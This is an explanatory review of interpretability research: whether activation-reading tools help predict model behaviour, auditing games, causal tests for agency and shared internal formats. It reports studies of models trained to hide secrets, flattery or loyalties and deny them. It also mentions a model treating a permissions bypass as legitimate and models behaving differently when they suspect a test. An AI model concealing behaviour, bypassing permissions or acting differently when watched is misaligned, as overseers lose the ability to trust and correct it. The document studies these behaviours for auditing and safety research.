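When one agent passes its cache to another, the second agent's transcript can lack the fact that determined the payment. Most runs have no such gap, because a network's weights and the tokens it receives fully determine its activations. An investigator who finds "damaged goods" in the activations of the kettle conversation learns nothing new, because the customer wrote that the kettle was cracked. Activations can still help by reflecting something in the weights that the conversation doesn't show, or by making explicit something in the text that a reader would miss.

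A fair test needs two investigators. One, the baseline, has only the transcript. The other has the same transcript and a tool that reads activations. Both answer questions whose answers the researchers can check. Without the baseline, a tool that merely repeated the transcript could look impressive.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, puts the limit formally. Let π be a forward pass, including the weights, A(π) the set of statements that are true of it, and X(π) whatever the investigator reads. The statements that a reading x can establish are

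A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }

or, in words, those that are true of every forward pass that would have given the same reading. Adding a tool to the transcript can enlarge this set only with statements that the transcript leaves open.

The formula assumes an investigator who draws every possible inference, but real investigators miss some. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B usually identified attributes such as the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. A stronger reader might have found the same clues in the text. On some other tasks, according to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), descriptions of activations seem to add nothing to what a model can get from the input text.

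### How CHIVE finds behaviour to explain

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the two-investigator comparison on mistakes and oddities that models produce without special training. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), takes most of its prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The model under study writes 30 responses to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes/no question, which a separate model uses from then on to count how often the behaviour occurs.

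An investigator agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and compares the rates. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the function's range in 87 per cent of responses. The error rate fell to 3 per cent when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", and to 57 per cent with the names "upper" and "lower". It stayed high, at 93 per cent, when the agent removed all the surrounding code. The original names evidently misled the model. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support each explanation, and CHIVE discards those with weak support.

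Karvonen and colleagues used the measured rates, rather than these written explanations, as ground truth. They labelled claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They marked a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and left out everything in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 13 points, so this gap excludes many cases that chance could have mislabelled. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had chosen each edit as worth testing. Further filters removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that a second run didn't reproduce, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

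### Three ways to put activations into words

The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could also call one of three tools up to five times.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Activations from a chosen stretch of the transcript, and a question in plain language | An answer in plain language |
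| Natural-language autoencoder | The activation at each of up to 32 chosen tokens | A free description of each activation |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activation at each of up to 32 chosen tokens | The 15 most active features at each token, with descriptions |

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in that prompt and add one activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

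h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

They trained oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about system prompts and exercises in predicting nearby text from activations alone.

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two networks. The first describes an activation h in words, and the second tries to rebuild h from that description. Training reduces 1 − cos(h, ĥ), where ĥ is the rebuilt version, so it doesn't directly reward a description for getting every detail right. Denamganaï tested one such autoencoder by checking which of two descriptions the second network turned into a vector closer to the real activation. The autoencoder's own description, which the test assumed to be true, produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one false detail, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the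 original produced the closer vector 60.2 per cent of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this is compatible with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not change them. Patching or steering would have been close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict.

### No gain over the transcript

None of the tools beat the transcript-only baseline. The table gives the AUCs for Gemma (0.5 is guessing).

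| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

In a separate claim-by-claim comparison of Opus's predictions, the differences from the baseline were −0.005 for the oracle, −0.012 for the natural-language autoencoder and −0.005 for the sparse autoencoder. These figures differ slightly from what the table implies. All the 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero. An AUC of 0.81 on 1,294 claims has a standard error of roughly 0.012, and comparing predictors on the same claims usually gives a smaller one. The experiment could have missed a tiny benefit, but it would probably have detected a gain of 0.05.

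Karvonen and colleagues looked for conditions under which the tools would help. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, restored the claims that their filters had removed, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without its reasoning mode, but the tools didn't help in any of these tests. With reasoning on, the transcript-only AUC rose to 0.87, although the written reasoning could mislead. In one case, it gave a TV show's fame as the reason for a choice that depended mainly on the show's place in a list.

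The models also showed no advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about how edits change Qwen's behaviour. Qwen could in principle have drawn on its own internal state, but it did no better than Llama. When both predicted Llama's behaviour, Llama did no better than Qwen.

### What the tool outputs left out

The predictor did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't. The predictor therefore lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25 that a reminder about writing replies would change the recommendation, and it was right. In another case, Gemma had filled in "xqc" as a Twitch channel name by copying a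 default value from an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would matter, and it was wrong.

The outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour the claim was about, but they seldom connected the two. A judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer supporting hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Those hints alone predicted whether a claim was true with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Combining the two raised the transcript-only AUC by 0.001. When given the outputs, the predictor may have treated the lack of a stated link as evidence that no link existed. With the natural-language autoencoder,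 its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

The link may not be in the activations. Suppose that two networks read the kettle complaint, both have a "damaged goods" feature with an activation of 2, and both issue a refund. The feature adds 3 to the refund's logit in the first network but nothing in the second, where the refund depends on the customer's polite tone. A tool that reads the feature finds the same value in both networks, but only the first would change its answer if the kettle had arrived intact. The difference is in the weights. Karvonen and colleagues raise both this possibility and the more hopeful one that activations do contain the link but current tools fail to extract it, and their results are consistent with either.

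In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give reasons why the result may not extend further. They note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and that more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations. Anyone able to sample the model could also have found the answers by editing the prompt, whereas Anthropic mostly uses these tools where no such check exists. A co-author gives an example in a comment under the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. A model might refrain from serious harm because it suspects a test, without writing that down. Checking this by editing the prompt would require a scenario that seems real and offers a chance to do serious harm, which is very hard to build. In the same comment, the co-author calls CHIVE a fair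 test on which the tools could plausibly have helped.

Another defence of the tools is that they suggest explanations for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have included hints.

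### Models trained to hide something

The same kinds of tool had done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a secret or a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to identify it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained some models to hint at a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. They trained others to answer as though they knew the user's gender but deny knowing it, and others to follow an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing its content. They then gave a small auditor model one prompt and response, either alone or with information from the trained model's activations.

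On ordinary prompts, the extra information significantly raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues then extracted the same kind of information from the original models, before the secret training. This didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control is good evidence that the tools detected what the training added.

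*Activation Oracles* reports that, on models of this kind, an oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. This comparison is between interpretability methods, so it doesn't measure the gain over reading the transcript.

In a larger game, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tools improve an auditor's results. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The auditor without such tools could still chat with the model, so the baseline was stronger than a fixed transcript.

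The tools' value depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. With the milder training against confession, five tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from example conversations, success stayed at about 34 per cent. Two of the five tools were forms of steering, which changes activations, so reading activations can't account for all of the gain. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

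Activations gave the auditor information that the existing transcript lacked, but prompting the model more, or differently, often revealed more. Across all 56 models, tools that had another model generate many varied prompts raised the success rate from 35.5 per cent to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues could extract two of their three kinds of secret more than 90 per cent of the time by making the model continue a text that had already begun to reveal the secret.

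CHIVE and the auditing games differ in what the transcript already showed. When a conversation never mentions gold but a tool keeps reporting "gold", the auditor has a strong clue, because the concept is out of place. In CHIVE, the cause was a visible feature of the prompt, such as a parameter name, and the difficulty was telling which of many visible features mattered. The encoded instruction is an intermediate case, since it was in the prompt but the auditor couldn't decode it.

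Narrow training can also make a secret unnaturally easy to read from a model's activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without unrelated conversations, and the activation tools were unrealistically effective. For the published version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-word examples.

### Detecting a state and showing that it mattered

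So far, activation tools have given auditors extra information mainly when training had put something into the weights that wasn't stated in the transcript. They have also helped a small model notice attributes of a text that it otherwise missed. In both cases, success meant detecting something. The auditor, for example, had to name the secret but didn't have to show that it had caused a particular reply.

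Claims about real models often treat what is detected in the activations as a cause of the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues quote a finding from one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, and reading the activations doesn't test that. Researchers also often read activations after the action, and a representation of past deception may be quite different from an intention to deceive.

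Testing the causal claim requires changing the suspected state, through the prompt or the activations, just as testing the probe that predicted the web agent's invalid actions required steering. Karvonen and colleagues recommend such interventions but admit that isolating a single cause is often hard. They would treat causal claims based on tool outputs as only suggestive until activation tools do better on tests like theirs.

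## Can a system's interface be discovered, or must it be chosen?

All the methods so far start with inputs and outputs that an analyst has picked. A simple electronic device, adapted from an example by the philosopher Oron Shagrir, suggests that experiments can't settle this choice by revealing which variables a system really uses.

The device has two input wires, each at a low or a high voltage, and one output wire. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If 1 stands for high and 0 for low, an analyst who wants to read the output as a single bit has to group the middle voltage with either high or low.

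| Inputs | Output voltage | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| High, low | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| High, high | High | 1 | 1 |

The third column is the logical function AND, and the fourth is OR. The voltages are the same in both cases, so measuring them more accurately won't show which function the device computes. The function also depends on the labels. If 1 stands for low on every wire, the grouping that gave AND gives OR.

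Describing the device's outputs as "low", "middle" and "high" also groups voltages together, because voltage is continuous. A finer description might count 3.1 and 3.2 volts as different outputs. This counts against saying that the device really computes a function with three output values, and that AND and OR are just simplified descriptions of it.

### One system, many computations

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, generalise the problem. Suppose that a physical system evolves according to a rule f, and an abstract computer evolves according to a rule g. An encoding φ assigns to each state y of the computer a set of physical states that stand for it, and these sets don't overlap. The physical system emulates the computer if

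f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))

In words, if the system starts at time t in any physical state that stands for y, then at time t′ it is in a state that stands for the state the computer would have reached from y.

Many encodings can satisfy this condition for the same system. Wolpert and Korbel sketch a proof for systems that can run any program. The starting state of such a system represents both a program and its data. If an analyst considers only the starting states that contain one program, and counts only the data as input, the system computes whatever that program computes. Similarly, if we fix a language model's system prompt and count only the user's message as input, the same network can handle refund requests under one prompt and translate text under another.

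Without further limits, the encoding can also perform the whole computation. It could represent the question 17 × 24 by a physical state that already stands for 408, and then the system's state would not have to change. Wolpert and Korbel suggest ruling this out by limiting the time or memory needed to compute the encoding and decoding. But an analyst studying a very hard computation might want to allow encodings and decodings that are equally powerful.

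A computer's designer chooses its decoding in advance, but for brains, cells and insect colonies, an investigator has to infer or impose one. A language model falls partly into each group. Engineers decided which token each index stands for, so the network's outer interface has an official interpretation. No one decided what an activation in the twelfth layer stands for, so investigators have to infer or impose a decoding there.

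A device's surroundings can also settle how to group its voltages. If the device's output goes to a motor that starts only at high voltage, the device works as an AND gate in that circuit. If it goes to a lamp that lights at middle or high voltage, it works as an OR gate. Anyone can then find the grouping by experiment, for example by testing when the motor starts. However, that grouping describes the device and the motor together, and someone had to decide to include the motor. If both the motor and the lamp are connected, the device works as both gates at once.

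### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find a system's decisions by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

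Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

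pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Changing p or q can reverse the best choice:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the utility, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial changes an ordinary variable, while moving the cheese in every trial changes a mechanism. Only changes to mechanisms can reveal adaptation, because they give the mouse a chance to learn about the change.

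The discovery algorithm first looks for causal arrows. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, it holds the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. For the mouse, it finds arrows from both p and q to the decision rule, because the mouse changes direction when either one crosses 0.5.

It then tests whether the mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake or only as a means to something else. An arrow from q to the decision rule counts as terminal if the rule still responds to q after the experimenter cuts off everything that getting the cheese affects, but stops responding once the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. The arrow from q meets both conditions. The arrow from p fails the first, because a mouse whose position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese has no reason to care about the ice.

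Finally, the algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. The choice D is therefore a decision, U is a utility, and the position X is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the correct result under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set each mechanism freely. Real systems adapt slowly and imperfectly, so the algorithm could miss some agents. It also counts a robot and a person as one agent if they have the same utility.

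### When a frozen policy fails the test

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

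Kenton and colleagues argue that most policies produced by reinforcement learning count as agents only when considered together with their training. After training, the policy is frozen and can't respond to a change in what its actions do, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They consider this result useful because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

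Language models are a harder case because their weights can stay frozen while their context changes. Suppose the shop's refund tool breaks and starts charging customers instead of paying them. A forward pass on Monday's prompt would still give the refund call a high score. But if the charges appear in the tool's replies, the agent might stop calling the tool after a few requests.

Whether this counts as adaptation depends on how the analyst divides the run. If each refund request is a trial, like one of the mouse's attempts, the agent has learned from earlier trials and its decision rule has changed. If the whole history is one input, the network has applied the same rule to a different input. So the test for agency can give different results for the same weights, depending on which of the report's five boundaries the analyst uses.

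### One agent or two

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the description of a system includes. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a component called the critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and another called the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the critic gives "left" a value of 2 and "right" a value of 5, so the actor chooses right. The environment then changes so that left brings the higher reward. The actor still chooses right if the experimenter holds the critic's estimates fixed, but switches to left once the critic is allowed to learn the new rewards.

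The algorithm therefore finds two agents. The critic adapts to the environment, because its utility depends on how well it predicts the reward. The actor adapts only to the critic. But if the analyst leaves out the critic's estimates and records only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the algorithm finds one agent that acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

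A third description, plausible but wrong, treats the critic as an agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism, which leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The experiments rule it out by showing that the actor also adapts, but they don't determine which of the two accurate descriptions to use.

### The variables come first

The algorithm needs a list of variables, and a way to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. It can't produce this list itself. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

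| Variables in the model | What counts as the decision | What counts as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | The blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | The thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | The blueprint | The thermometer |

A designer draws a blueprint to get a particular thermometer, and wants that thermometer because it will give correct readings. The thermometer can correctly be treated as a decision, a goal or neither, depending on what else is in the model. Similarly, the kettle agent's note to itself changes roles when the boundary moves.

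Omitting mechanisms can be more serious, because it can hide what a system has an incentive to influence. To discourage a recommendation system from changing people's opinions, researchers proposed rewarding it for the clicks that a model of each user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. A diagram of the ordinary variables suggests that the system then has no incentive to influence opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to data on how people reacted to past recommendations, a change in people's reactions would change the predictions, and through them the system's policy. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not the user model is fit to such data, so the difference shows only in the arrows between mechanisms.

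Given a set of variables, experiments can show that a rock isn't an agent, that a mouse cares about cheese and not about ice, and that a proposed diagram is wrong. The analyst still has to choose the variables and the level of detail.

### Why a network might have internal interfaces

A network's own organization might make it easier to choose an interface inside it. Suppose one part of the network works out what a complaint is about and another selects a remedy. The second part can use the first part's output only if a given pattern of activation means the same thing in every prompt. There are too many possible complaints for each to have its own code, so the code would probably combine separate elements, such as one for the product and one for the fault. It would be easier for a third part that needed the same information to learn the existing code than for the first part to learn a new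 one. If this is right, parts that work together should develop stable data formats, and an analyst who decoded one of these formats could read everything encoded in it.

A related argument starts from the number of ways to build a working system. Consider two electronic components in a row that someone trains together to pass on a 0 as a 0 and a 1 as a 1. The training says nothing about the voltage between them. Let A_i(b) be the range of voltages that represents bit b at point i. Component i, with settings θ_i, works if

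f_i(x, θ_i) ∈ A_{i+1}(b) for every x in A_i(b)

Once the ranges are fixed, each component can vary independently, so we multiply their numbers of working settings to count the working combinations. Suppose one choice of ranges allows 100 settings of the first component and 1,000 of the second, while another allows 1,000 and 10. The first choice has 100,000 working combinations and the second has 10,000. If training resulted in a random working combination, it would be ten times as likely to be one from the first choice. We should then expect networks to have the interfaces that the most combinations of settings can implement.

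Training might leave few settings free to vary, because a large network can nearly always use spare capacity to make its predictions slightly better. One response is to count the free settings separately for each input. For example, the settings that store the location of the Eiffel Tower make no difference to the output on most prompts. Groups of settings that are free on the same inputs might reveal the network's parts.

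Both arguments also presuppose separate parts, which a network may not have. In the electronic example, the designer decided where one component ends and the next begins. A network has no such boundary, unless we count one after every layer. Even if it does contain separate parts, each might read the same information differently, leaving no common format to decode.

### A shared format in Claude

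In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a common format, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that specialised processes in the brain work separately and post a few of their results to a shared workspace, where many other processes can read them. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and say that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

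The researchers first calculated how a small change to an activation h in layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the network's usual final steps ranks the tokens that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. This method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

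The model's output tokens therefore define the candidate interface, so it is unsurprising that the J-space affects which words the model writes. For instance, replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" one changed the model's answer from soccer to rugby. The more informative experiments test for effects that the definition doesn't guarantee.

In one of these, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, similar swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the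 answer, rather than that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether directions outside the J-space would work as well. They built representations of concepts without using the lens, split each into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

| Part exchanged | Names the new item among its top five outputs | Gives the new answer to a two-step question |
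|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | No effect | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in the first test and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. The remainder lost most of its effect when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. This is good evidence that the J-space matters for more than naming things.

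### How widely the network reads it

A shared format should let different computations use the same representation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for France with the one for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. This produced the right answer for China each time. They then ran 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

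That is well short of every case. The failures were mostly concepts that had appeared only weakly in the lens, especially number words. Small numbers may bypass the J-space, or the model may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The weights provide some further support. In the middle layers, the small networks that transform each row amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some attention heads seemed to specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. When the researchers added a concept to the activations on the user's message, the model reported it in 54 per cent of cases. When they disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads, the rate fell to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads in the same layers didn't lower it.

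But a lot of information takes routes outside the J-space. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the character count. No numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

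An analyst who decoded only the J-space would therefore miss much of what the network uses, contrary to the more optimistic version of the argument for internal interfaces. The results support the idea of a format that many later computations can read, but they don't show separate modules sending messages to one another. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the network consists of such modules.

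### Where the shared format begins

By several measures, the J-space carries meaningful content from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Before that range, the lens shows little that people can interpret, and after it, the lens mostly shows the next token. But all these measures depend on the lens, so the apparent starting point could result from a limitation of the method.

One experiment avoids this problem. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, the activation stayed close to what one country or the other would have produced, and switched abruptly between the two as the proportions changed.

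At an electronic interface, a component similarly takes in a slightly wrong voltage and passes on a cleaner one. The experiment shows a change at about the depth the lens had indicated, and a boundary that two different methods find is less likely to be an artifact of either one. The experiment still doesn't show that the network has a component there.

The vocabulary still affects what the J-lens can find, because the lens gives a direction only to concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. In some layers, the network amplified certain sparse autoencoder features more strongly than the J-lens directions, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the lens captures only part of the real workspace. They also describe the limit on the number of directions that can combine as somewhat arbitrary. The experiments suggest that there is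 a shared format to discover, but the researchers chose the terms they use to describe it.

### Several algorithms for the same network

Several explanations may fit a network even after an analyst has fixed its inputs, outputs and internal variables. The usual standard for such explanations is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map connects the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

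Researchers test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. They run the network on a source input and copy the activations thought to represent one of the algorithm's variables into a run on a base input. The network's output should then match the algorithm's output for the base input with that variable set to its value from the source input. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs match.

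Suppose a shop gives a refund only if the goods are damaged, the claim is on time and the customer has a receipt. Algorithm A first combines damage and timing into "valid claim", then checks the receipt. Algorithm B first combines timing and the receipt into "paperwork in order", then checks for damage. Both give the same answer for all eight possible inputs. Now suppose the middle layer of a small network has three units, one for each condition, and the next step issues a refund only if all three are on. In the base case, all three conditions are met, and in the source case, the goods aren't damaged.

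| Algorithm | Units copied from the source | Algorithm's prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Damage and timing | No refund, because "valid claim" is false | No refund |
| B | Timing and receipt | Refund, because "paperwork in order" is true | Refund |

Both algorithms correctly predict the network's output here for all 64 combinations of base and source, so each has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Yet the middle layer hasn't combined any of the facts. Both algorithms would fail a stricter test that required a single unit to carry "valid claim" or "paperwork in order".

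Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this kind of ambiguity by searching exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks. More than one circuit could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. When they started from the algorithms instead, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. The results show that an explanation can pass the standard tests without being the only one that does, but because the networks computed simple logical functions, they don't show how common the problem is in large models.

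### Maps that do the work themselves

The ambiguity gets much worse if the map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as the analyst likes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm.

Roughly, the reason is that different inputs usually produce different activations. A powerful enough map can therefore identify the input from its activation and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. To change a variable, it can select an activation that makes the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. The network then appears to follow the algorithm even though the map is doing the computation. This is the same loophole as the encoding that turns 17 × 24 directly into 408.

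Sutter and colleagues also showed this on untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. With complicated enough maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and rescale activations but can't do much computation of their own. The J-lens is also linear. This precaution is sensible but assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. If it doesn't, a linear map will miss an algorithm that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

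A useful check is to apply the same method to an untrained network, which should fail. Another is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others that require different answers. Neither check would separate the two refund algorithms, because their maps only copy units and their predictions are always right. But changing one unit at a time would show that the network's last step uses all three facts directly, without computing "valid claim" or "paperwork in order" along the way.
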